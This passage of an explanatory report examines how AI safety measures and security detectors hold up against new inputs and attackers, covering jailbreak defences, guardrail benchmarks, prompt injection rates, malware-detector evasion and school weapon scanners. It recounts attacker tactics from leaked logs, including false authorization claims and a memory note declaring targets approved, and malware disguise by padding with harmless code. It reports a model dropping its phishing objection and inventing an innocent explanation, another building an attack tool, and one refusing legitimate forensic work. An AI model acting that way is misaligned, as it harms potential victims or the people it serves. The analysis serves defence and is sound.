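Han and colleagues trained three models, with 4 billion to about 20 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate model to attack each one. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of the test requests before the new training and on 0% to 1% afterward. With an older method, which trains on refusals written in advance, the average attack success rate was about 5% in the detailed results, though the abstract implies 13%. The older method also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on three general tests, while the new method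 preserved much more of the model's ability.

This is good evidence that safety training can extend well beyond its examples, at least in small models. But even zero successful attacks on 100 requests would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.6%, and KataGo's defenses also looked strong until someone trained a better adversary. A more basic limit is that the frozen copy must already refuse the plain request, since otherwise there is no refusal to imitate.

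Another approach is to detect jailbreaks without training on any. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks which known harmless prompts a new prompt most resembles at each layer. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts, whereas jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move away from them. On Llama 2, a 2023 model, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks. It raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. On another 2023 model, it still caught 85% of jailbreaks when attackers tuned their prompts against it. These figures are impressive for unfamiliar attacks, but most of the alarms would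 be false if jailbreaks were rare, as with the phishing filter.

### Guardrail models and new prompts

Many companies add a *guardrail model*, a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. The classifier has its own training distribution, which can also have gaps.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and included both known jailbreaks and harmless conversations. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful aim as business, research or other professional work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to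 49.7%.

These figures partly reflect the mix of prompts. Only 800 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that approved everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of more than 30 points even though its behavior had not changed. Young's other figures can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each model correctly flagged. The estimates are ranges because Young does not report how each model handled the ten harmless new prompts.

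| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

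The three strongest models really got much worse, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, because it flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was steady but not very good. It flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Young suggests that such a model may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. On these numbers, I would still prefer its larger relative, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which did about as well on the new prompts and far better on the old ones.

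The strong models may have fallen so far because they had trained on some of the public prompts, which would have inflated their scores on those prompts. Or the new prompts may have been harder or of a different kind. Young accepts that the study can't separate these explanations.

The differences among the public prompts suggest that the kind of prompt matters a lot. Across all ten models, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the blunt harmful requests in one public collection, but 55% to 57% on public jailbreaks. It was 77% on new prompts with a research framing and 97% on those with a corporate one. Some of the new prompts may also be mislabeled. One of Young's printed examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Many reviewers would call that question harmless. A fairer test of overlap with training data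 would use new prompts written in the blunt style of the public ones. If the guardrails still did well, memorization would be an unlikely explanation.

The sample is also small. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, and some categories contain only ten prompts. That margin is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy, but it doesn't account for the larger problem that Young chose which kinds of attack to write. The paper's breakdown by source also adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, although the published accuracies fit the smaller total.

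Two of the guardrails sometimes failed in a way that resembles competing objectives. They answered prompts instead of classifying them, and some answers contained the harmful material the guardrails were supposed to block. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young thinks this was probably because both were built on general-purpose assistants and kept their tendency to be helpful after the later training.

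### Prompt injection as a mismatch of situation

Chatbots learned to follow instructions in conversations where nearly all instructions came from the company running the chatbot or the person using it. A model that works as an agent also reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, and a sentence in a stranger's email can be worded exactly like one from the user.

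Training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to protect it from instructions hidden in the content it reads, because those instructions may be harmless in themselves. Whether an agent should obey an instruction to forward an invoice, for example, depends on who wrote it. The agent should do so if the user asks, but obeying the same instruction hidden in an incoming email could hand the invoice to a thief.

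Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*. Shida and colleagues describe three levels: the system's instructions come first, the user's second and material from third parties last. But a model has to learn this ranking from examples. A simple rule against obeying files would be wrong, because a user may ask an agent to follow the setup guide in a folder. The agent then has to work out which instructions in the guide belong to the task.

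Recent tests show that instructions hidden in outside material are harder for models to resist than a user's own attempts to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's August 2026 update to its *system card*, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Direct attacks, which come from the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, hidden in material the model received through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the related models Terra and Luna. These are averages over OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a real breach. If Sol's rate did apply to a web page that 1,000 agents visited, the attack would succeed against about 38 of them.

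Anthropic's figures show how much safeguards added around a model can matter. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A few months earlier, it reported that safeguards had lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Newer models have improved further on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the system card for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI use different attacks and settings, so these percentages can't be used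 to rank their models against each other.

Refusals of harmful requests have improved less steadily. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the company had to adjust the model's refusal boundaries because its resistance to jailbreaks had declined, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. More capable models evidently don't automatically get better at refusing, as Wei and colleagues argued in 2023.

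### What real attackers typed

If unfamiliar requests were the main weakness in practice, real attackers should use odd encodings and elaborate constructions. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, had a rare chance to check this when it analyzed logs that hackers and other users had left behind while using AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It published the analysis in August 2026.

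Talos found that most of the time, people claimed they had permission for what they were asking, and the model complied. They said they owned the equipment, or were taking part in a hacking competition or a *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Some split a task into innocent-looking pieces or used neutral words for hostile actions, but Talos found no sophisticated encoding. One person saved a note in the model's memory stating that all targets were approved, so he didn't have to repeat the claim in each session.

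In one case, a man wanted to send tens of millions of emails disguised as account updates. The model objected that the recipients had no accounts with his company and called the plan close to phishing. After he replied that the addresses came from a website he used to run, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

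The evidence has limits. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from people who had exposed them online by mistake, and more careful attackers may use better methods. Talos gives no overall success rate, and models sometimes refused or required proof of authorization. After one refusal, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards. Some of the people may also have been telling the truth, since Talos often couldn't tell criminals from legitimate testers.

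Even so, the findings are a problem for any account based only on unfamiliar inputs. Security professionals make requests like these every day, so the training data probably includes many of them. The competing objectives explanation fits better, because the claim gives the model a reason to help. But the conflict between helpfulness and safety is only part of the difficulty. Helping is the right answer if the claim is true, and the conversation may contain nothing that shows whether it is.

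Suppose 90% of the people who send a message claiming to be authorized testers are telling the truth, and the other 10% are criminals. A model that receives only the message must treat them all alike. If it always helps, it helps every criminal, and if it always refuses, it turns away nine testers for each criminal it stops. More varied training data could teach the model that 90% of senders are authorized, but not which ones are lying. Training the model to ignore wording when deciding whether to refuse wouldn't help either, because the claim of authorization is the part of the wording that should change the answer.

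The same difficulty may explain some of Young's results. The guardrails did worst on prompts with a corporate framing, and a guardrail can't check whether someone really works for a supplier.

Better training could still fix some of the cases that Talos describes. The file names contradicted the emailer's story, and a more careful model would have noticed. Another man said he was testing the defenses of his home network, but his later messages showed that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model started to object only after it had built him a working attack tool.

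Refusing more often can also hinder legitimate security work. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 a model refused to analyze forensic data for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was dealing with a break-in. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos's Nick Biasini said it was "really tough, honestly, to see a path forward" that would support legitimate testers and keep criminals out.

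One option is to verify who is asking before the conversation starts. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's generally available model, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks, and organizations can apply to a verification program for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Verification provides information that the wording of a request cannot, but it applies to an account, and accounts can be stolen. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos logs already appeared to be using compromised company accounts.

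## How do AI detectors already used for security hold up?

Malware detectors are probably the best measured of the AI systems used for security. Researchers have large collections of harmful and harmless programs, many with at least an approximate date, so they can train a detector on older programs and test it on newer ones. They can also disguise malware and count how often it gets through. Much less is public about the cameras and scanners that look for weapons in schools. The main evidence is a handful of incidents and the sometimes conflicting explanations from companies, school districts and a regulator.

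### How a detector reads a program

Many malware detectors examine a program's file without running it. A Windows program file begins with headers that tell the operating system how to load it, followed by sections that hold the code, text and images. Developers have to turn this content into numbers before a model can use it.

Some malware detectors rely on features chosen by experts. EMBER, a well-known feature set for Windows programs, includes details from the file's headers, the properties of each section, the names of the Windows functions that the program uses, and statistics about its bytes and text. A model then learns which combinations indicate malware. MalConv, a neural network, instead reads up to two million of a program's raw bytes and learns its own patterns. Android detectors often use thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text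 messages or contains a particular web address.

Programs come to differ from a detector's training data even when nobody is trying to fool it. Criminals write new kinds of malware, and developers of harmless apps adopt functions that didn't exist when the detector was trained. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) found this change, called concept drift, in both harmless web addresses and those that some malware generates to contact its operators. The study used nine years of data to test three existing detectors on addresses newer than those they were trained on. Even detectors trained on 2023 data got much worse within a year or two, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. False alarms also rose, because harmless addresses change too. The study's own detector wrongly flagged "jgpnis", an abbreviation for the public transport service of the Serbian city of Niš.

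Someone who disguises malware has to keep it working. Removing a suspicious function might break the program, but adding harmless material usually won't. Suppose a simple detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any program whose total is above zero. If a piece of malware scores 3 and the attacker copies in ten fragments of harmless code that each lower the total by 0.4, the score drops to −1. The detector no longer flags the program, although it does the same damage. The training data probably contained few programs that combined malicious functions with so much borrowed code, so the attacker has deliberately produced an out-of-distribution input.

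In practice, drift and disguise overlap. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that criminals keep changing their programs partly to escape detection.

### Why the early scores were too high

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that published Android malware detectors had reached scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 on tests that were much easier than real use.

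These were *F1 scores*, which combine *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, the share of malware that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags every app as malware has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of test apps that are malware. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.95 if that share is 90% but only 0.18 if it is 10%. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to about 19%, but the score of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

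Many researchers also ignored time when they tested detectors. They shuffled apps from all years before dividing them into training and test sets, so a detector could be trained on a 2016 member of a malware family and then tested on a 2014 member. In real use, it would encounter new families that had no relatives in its training data.

Pendlebury and colleagues retested two malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When the training and test sets both mixed apps from all three years, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Trained on 2014 apps and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. An unrealistically high share of malware hid this decline. With the years in order but 90% malware in both training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, about what a detector would get by flagging every app as malware.

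Some studies also took their malware and harmless apps from different periods. A detector can then do well by recognizing newer Android functions, which indicate an app's age, not whether it is malicious. This is the same kind of shortcut as the metal token that identified the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays.

More realistic testing changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, but it did worst over the two years covered by that testing. A neural network that used Drebin's features had the best average, 0.64, although Drebin itself was ahead for the first few months. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines considered malicious. Those apps made up about 13% of the source collection and were probably the hardest to classify.

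Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that biased tests inflated the scores. Drift was less pronounced in the Windows programs and PDF files they examined, so the Android figures are a poor guide to how fast other detectors lose accuracy.

### Thirty Windows detectors on the same test

A more recent comparison found large declines on Windows as well. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 programs, all from 2017 or earlier. They scored each detector between 0 and 1 for its performance at deployment, performance over time, robustness to attack, and speed.

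The deployment score is the F1 score on programs that the researchers had randomly held back from the same collection. For six of the detectors, including all five in the table below, they set the threshold so that 1% of harmless programs would trigger an alarm. The other 24 decide by majority vote, and the researchers did not adjust their false alarm rates. The score over time uses the same settings on 125,921 programs dated between January 2019 and April 2022. It is the average F1 score over ten four-month periods, with periods that contain more programs counting for more.

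To compute the robustness score, the researchers disguised 5,000 malware samples from the original collection. They overwrote header bytes that Windows doesn't need, inserted material between the headers and the first section, or added up to 50 sections copied from harmless programs. Each attack could query a detector up to 500 times and keep the changes that worked best. The score summarizes how much of the disguised malware the detector still catches as the changes grow from a few bytes to several megabytes.

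| Detector | What it reads | At deployment | Over time | Under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EMBER decision trees | hand-built features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv | first 500 kilobytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv | first 2 megabytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | the file as a grayscale picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

A buyer could not have chosen between MalConv and the decision trees from their deployment scores alone. Ponte and colleagues credit the expert knowledge in the hand-built features for the difference on the other tests. An expert knows, for example, that the Windows functions a program uses are a clue to its purpose. A network that learns from raw bytes may learn patterns that happen to separate the training files but are easy to dilute. ResNet18 failed against even the weakest attacks, perhaps because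 a block of inserted bytes disrupts the picture.

BBDnn may have held up partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and much of the material the attacks added probably lay beyond that point. An attacker who knew this would try to place the harmless material earlier. Six variants of BBDnn did worse than the original, at 0.45 to 0.62. They were built with methods meant to guarantee resistance to small changes, but the attacks added megabytes of new material. The variants examine many samples or pieces of a file and take a vote, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that the pieces copied from harmless programs swung the result.

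The scores over time call for more caution because Ponte and colleagues dated the newer programs by a timestamp inside each file, which anyone can falsify. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) checked such timestamps in another large Windows collection. Only about 22% of the files in their main test set had a timestamp within 30 days of the file's first submission to a scanning service. In the training set, 24% of the harmless files and 45% of the malicious ones had obviously wrong dates, such as dates in the future. Ponte and colleagues removed implausible dates, but false dates that looked plausible would have remained.

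A bigger problem is that the newer programs came from a different collection. Differences in how the two collections were assembled, including their shares of malware, could have lowered the F1 scores even if no time had passed. The best detectors' scores also rose and fell from one period to the next instead of falling steadily. The results are good evidence that a detector can do much worse on programs from a different source, but they don't show how much of the decline was due to the programs' age.

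All these detectors are published research designs. Commercial antivirus products usually combine several methods, so the scores don't show how much malware gets past the antivirus software on an ordinary computer.

### Evading a detector that reveals only its verdict

Many attack experiments let the attacker see how suspicious the detector rates each file, which makes it easy to tell whether a change helped. A criminal may learn only whether the file was blocked. McFadden and colleagues tested whether that is enough to evade a detector, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024.

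Their attacker first trains a substitute detector on apps that the target's builders did not use. A program then practices against the substitute by trial and error. At each step, it either adds a fragment of code from a harmless app or submits the disguised malware for a verdict. It learns which fragments suit which malware and when to submit. The attacker then uses the trained program against the real target, with at most 20 submissions per app.

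Seven detector designs, three sets of features and two training years gave 42 possible targets and 42 possible substitutes. Across all 1,764 pairings, the attack got 78.8% of the malware past the target detector. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 submissions. When the design, features and training year all differed, the rate was still 73.0%.

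Much of this success required no learning. An attacker who added fragments at random and submitted at random times evaded detection in 59.4% of cases. Knowing how to attack helped, but the more basic weakness is that borrowed harmless code can change the verdict. Being able to retry also mattered. When the attacker used the substitute to disguise malware and submitted only the finished file to the target, just 43.3% got through.

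The 78.8% figure leaves out malware that some detectors missed even without changes, because the researchers attacked only with samples that every detector had caught unaltered. They put the misclassification rate for unaltered malware from 2022 at 63.8%. However, they calculated how each fragment would change a detector's features instead of rebuilding and running every altered app, so the results rely on earlier work that found fragments an attacker can add without breaking the malware.

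Detectors become easier to fool as they age. The attack evaded detection for 70.0% of malware from the same year as the detector's training data, about 79% from the following year, and 95.4% after three years. One likely reason is that newer malware already looks less like the training examples, so it needs less disguise.

### When updating undoes hardening

McFadden and colleagues then tried adversarial training. Over 15 rounds, they attacked each detector, added the successful disguises to its training data and retrained it. Afterward, attackers with full access to a detector evaded it only 9.9% of the time on average. The detectors lost some ordinary accuracy, with the average F1 score in the first month falling from 0.80 to 0.75.

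This protection was narrow. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the code fragments. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attackers who could use all the fragments succeeded 91.3% of the time. KataGo's defenses were similarly weak against attackers who varied the rings of stones.

Detectors also need regular updates to keep up with drift. Each month in the last experiment, defenders obtained correct labels for 400 apps that the detector was unsure about and retrained the detector on those apps. The table gives averages over three years.

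| Treatment | F1 score | Evasion, full-access attack | Evasion, verdict-only attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then updates that include new disguises | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did little against attacks, while hardening alone helped against attacks but did little for the F1 score. Updating a hardened detector in the ordinary way raised evasion from almost nothing to about 20%. The new apps in the update included no deliberately disguised malware, so retraining on them probably weakened what the detector had learned about disguises. Adding disguised copies of each month's new malware to the update prevented most of the increase in evasion.

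The lowest evasion rates in the table come from a static test, in which the attackers learned their methods before the defenders made any changes. When attackers could practice against the hardened detectors, their success rate rose from 0.1% to 9.9%. Attackers who practiced against the updated detectors might also do better than 0.6%. An F1 score of about 0.5 is not very good either. A detector would get that score if it caught half of the malware and half of its alarms were false.

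### Do language models resist drift?

A language model might be better at detecting new malware because criminals' aims change more slowly than their code. An app that locks the screen and demands money looks threatening whatever system functions it uses. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector runs each app for two minutes on a simulated phone and records the screen, the actions taken in the app and the system functions the app then calls. Three language model agents examine different parts of the record, and a fourth decides whether the app is malicious.

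Zeng and colleagues compared Moirae with conventional detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. On apps from 2017 to 2021, Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% every year. The accuracy of CL-Malware, the best conventional detector overall, fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021.

The comparison breaks the most basic rule in *TESSERACT*, that training data must come before test data. CL-Malware's training data ended five years before the 2021 apps, while the language models in Moirae, such as MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1, are far newer than any of the test apps. Their training text may well include security reports on the same malware families, or even on the same apps. Zeng and colleagues call the test apps unseen because they did no extra training on them, but they did not check what the models had already learned. One would expect steady accuracy from 2017 to 2021 if all five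 years came before the end of the models' training data.

Prior exposure may not fully explain Moirae's results, because it works from screenshots and recorded behavior. A memorized report would help only if the model connected it with what the app did. A fair test would use apps that first appeared after the language models' training data ended.

The published averages for 2017 to 2021 are also hard to compare. Moirae has the higher accuracy, 89.2% against 84.9%, but CL-Malware has the higher F1 score, 0.85 against 0.80. If each set of figures comes from one pooled test, the precision, recall and accuracy imply that malware made up about half of CL-Malware's test apps but only about a quarter of Moirae's. If Moirae had been tested on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, with the same error rate for each, its accuracy would have been about 87% and its F1 score about 0.87, both only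 about two points higher than CL-Malware's.

Moirae's recall fell to about 77% in 2021, so it missed nearly a quarter of the malware. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to harmful behavior that didn't start during the test run. A criminal could exploit the same limit by making malware wait for three minutes. Another could use on-screen text to tell the agents that the app is safe, since prompt injection works on other agents that read material from strangers. The experiments did not include either attack. Examining an app also took several hundred thousand tokens on average, which would be expensive for an app store checking every upload.

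### The missed gun at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a classmate, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. According to ABC 17 News, the school district had installed software from Omnilert in all its schools in February 2024. The software, which looks for visible guns in footage from ordinary security cameras, did not detect the shooter's pistol.

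The district and the company give different reasons. District spokesperson Sean Braisted said the shooter was too far from the cameras (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025). Omnilert said in a statement that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras (printed in full in WPLN News, *He survived the Antioch High shooting*). One of those cameras was in the cafeteria, but it faced a different part of the room. The company also believes the student kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

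A sharper camera or more training on distant guns might have helped if the gun was in the picture but too small to recognize. If the gun was outside the picture, the software had nothing to classify, and more training data would not have helped. Both accounts suggest that the problem was where the cameras were, more than an unfamiliar kind of gun. But Omnilert and the district both have an interest in the answer, because a wounded student is suing Omnilert and the district chose which cameras to cover.

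Omnilert says the same cafeteria camera later detected police officers' drawn guns, and that this proves the system was working. The detection is good evidence that the software was on and could recognize some guns from that position, but weak evidence about whether it could detect a student's pistol, since officers with drawn guns in plain view are probably among the easier cases.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the shooter was trying to fool the software. He apparently hid the gun as anyone bringing one into a school would. But this kind of detector can't detect a gun until it is in view, and by then there may be only seconds left to respond. The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added scanners from another company, Evolv, in its middle and high schools.

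### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

Nine months later, Omnilert's software made the opposite mistake at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. On the evening of October 20, 2025, it flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a possible gun. Police handcuffed and searched the student.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline. The software issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, trained safety staff had looked at the image and canceled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

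A district spokesperson said the principal had not realized the alert was canceled, according to ABC 17 News. The district sends both alerts and cancellations to administrators for their information, but only the central safety staff are supposed to decide whether to call the police. So an administrator who notices the alert but misses the cancellation will believe there is an armed person on campus.

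Unfamiliar data may have contributed to the software's error. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security*, blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way the student held it. A training set could easily lack that combination. But the company also said the image closely resembled a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner. If it did, a detector that misses few guns might flag it no matter how well it was trained. The student, who saw the picture, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The reviewers evidently agreed, since they canceled the alert within two minutes.

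The student was only holding a snack, and nobody was trying to deceive the software. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. That is a reasonable description of the first two minutes, when people caught the error, as the design relies on them to do. The police came because of what happened 11 minutes later. A more accurate detector would make such episodes rarer, but the district could have prevented this one by sending administrators only the alerts its staff had confirmed. The district has announced mainly training and reminders about the existing procedure.

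The district's Omnilert system covers more than 7,000 cameras. Neither the district nor the company has said in these statements how many alerts the system produces or how many are false, so one incident is little evidence of its error rates.

### Evolv's scanners

The Nashville district added Evolv's scanners after the shooting. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already brought a case against the company in November 2024, accusing it of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The scanners were in more than 800 schools. People walk through without emptying their pockets while the machine uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of what they are carrying.

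In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student brought into a school and that was then used to stab another student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that rate applied to everyone, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 harmless ones every morning. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports, citing the court filing, that scanners also missed an off-duty police officer's gun and flagged a student's lunchbox.

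The main cause seems to be that weapons and ordinary belongings look similar to the sensor, with unfamiliar data at most a contributing factor. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC says in its complaint that the scanners detect only metal. Laptops and binders contain metal too, and a knife may produce a weaker or less distinctive signal than a laptop does. Changing the sensitivity can't separate objects that look alike to the sensor. Schools may also be harder to screen than stadiums because nearly every student carries a bag full of such objects. The student walked through the scanner, so its placement was not the problem, and the FTC does not suggest that anyone had disguised the knife.

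Evolv settled these allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The company says the FTC objected to its past marketing and did not challenge the core efficacy of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. That reading is narrow, because the complaint alleges that the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

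Schools that looked for outside evidence before buying could also have been misled. Evolv advertised a report by a sports security center as fully independent testing. According to the complaint, the company had helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report.

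## Which defences narrow the gap, and what does each leave open?

Builders can defend a system by changing what it learns from, how it learns, what it does when it is unsure, or what surrounds it. Each defence stops some adversaries but does little against others, so the choice depends on the threat model.

### Wider and more varied data

After its system failed to detect people hidden under a cardboard box, the Squad X team could have trained it on recordings of people under boxes, behind branches and in mid-somersault. Tamang and colleagues sort methods of this kind by what builders know about the deployment distribution. In *transfer learning*, builders have some labeled examples from the new setting and continue training on them. In *domain adaptation*, they have inputs from the new setting but no labels. In *domain generalization*, they have no data from the new setting, so they try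 to make the model learn features that hold in many settings. Builders who expect an adversary are usually in this position.

Training on broad data can help a lot, as CLIP's results on oddly placed objects showed. It also seems to be a good starting point for resisting attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained image networks to six tasks with few training examples, such as telling aircraft models apart, and trained them to resist small changes to the pixels. The best network had been pretrained on ordinary photographs in about 22,000 categories. Networks whose earlier training had included attacks did better only when the later training was short or adjusted just the last layer.

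When defenders broaden the training data, an adversary can look for what it still lacks. Suppose an intruder can think of 1,000 disguises and the detector's training covers 900 of them. If he tries them in random order, he will need about ten attempts on average to find one that works. If the training covers 990, he will need about 91. More data makes the search longer, but the remaining disguises are probably the ones the builders found hardest to imagine. Broader training can also create new openings. For example, CLIP learned to recognize text in images, and then classified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod.

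### Adversarial training

Builders can also look for the gaps themselves. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case error:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and Δ(x) is again the set of changes the adversary may make. The "max" is an attack on the current model, and the "min" is training, which adjusts θ until even the most harmful allowed change does little damage.

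Nobody can calculate the maximum loss exactly for a large network, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* approximates it with *projected gradient descent*. This attack takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step it pulls the picture back inside the allowed limits. The researchers started it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the runs for each picture ended at similar losses. This suggests that the attack wasn't missing changes that would raise the loss much more, although it can't rule them out. With the usual ten steps per example, training against this attack takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

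The method was an advance. In 2017 it produced a network that read more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks tested. On the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy under attack was 46%, or more than 64% when the attackers had to work from a substitute model.

Protection tends to be limited to the kinds of attack used in training because the formula counts only changes in Δ(x). If Δ(x) lets each pixel change by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps, a cardboard box adds nothing to the loss, so training does not directly correct the network's answer to it. Any resistance to boxes would be an accidental side effect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested existing defences on attacks not used in their training and found that they gave "little robustness".

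Newer results are somewhat better. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trained its networks on one type of attack and tested them on unaltered pictures, three types of small calculated change, and common problems such as snow and blur. The best network's accuracy averaged about 66% over all tasks and conditions. Networks that did well in one condition also tended to do well in the others (the average rank correlation was about 0.8). But part of that correlation may exist only because some networks are better at everything, and the three calculated attacks are closely related.

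An adversary can also use the same kind of change but make it larger. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the size of change the test allows. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking when the researchers varied the size of one common type of change. A buyer who doesn't know how large a change attackers will make can't tell from a single score which defence is best.

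Builders can widen Δ(x) by adding more kinds of attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses 21, including fog, polka dots and a kaleidoscope effect. A longer list makes an attacker's work harder, but KataGo and the hardened malware detectors both failed against variations their builders had left out.

### Guarantees from random noise

When an adversarially trained network passes a test, its builders know only that the attacks they tried did not work. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

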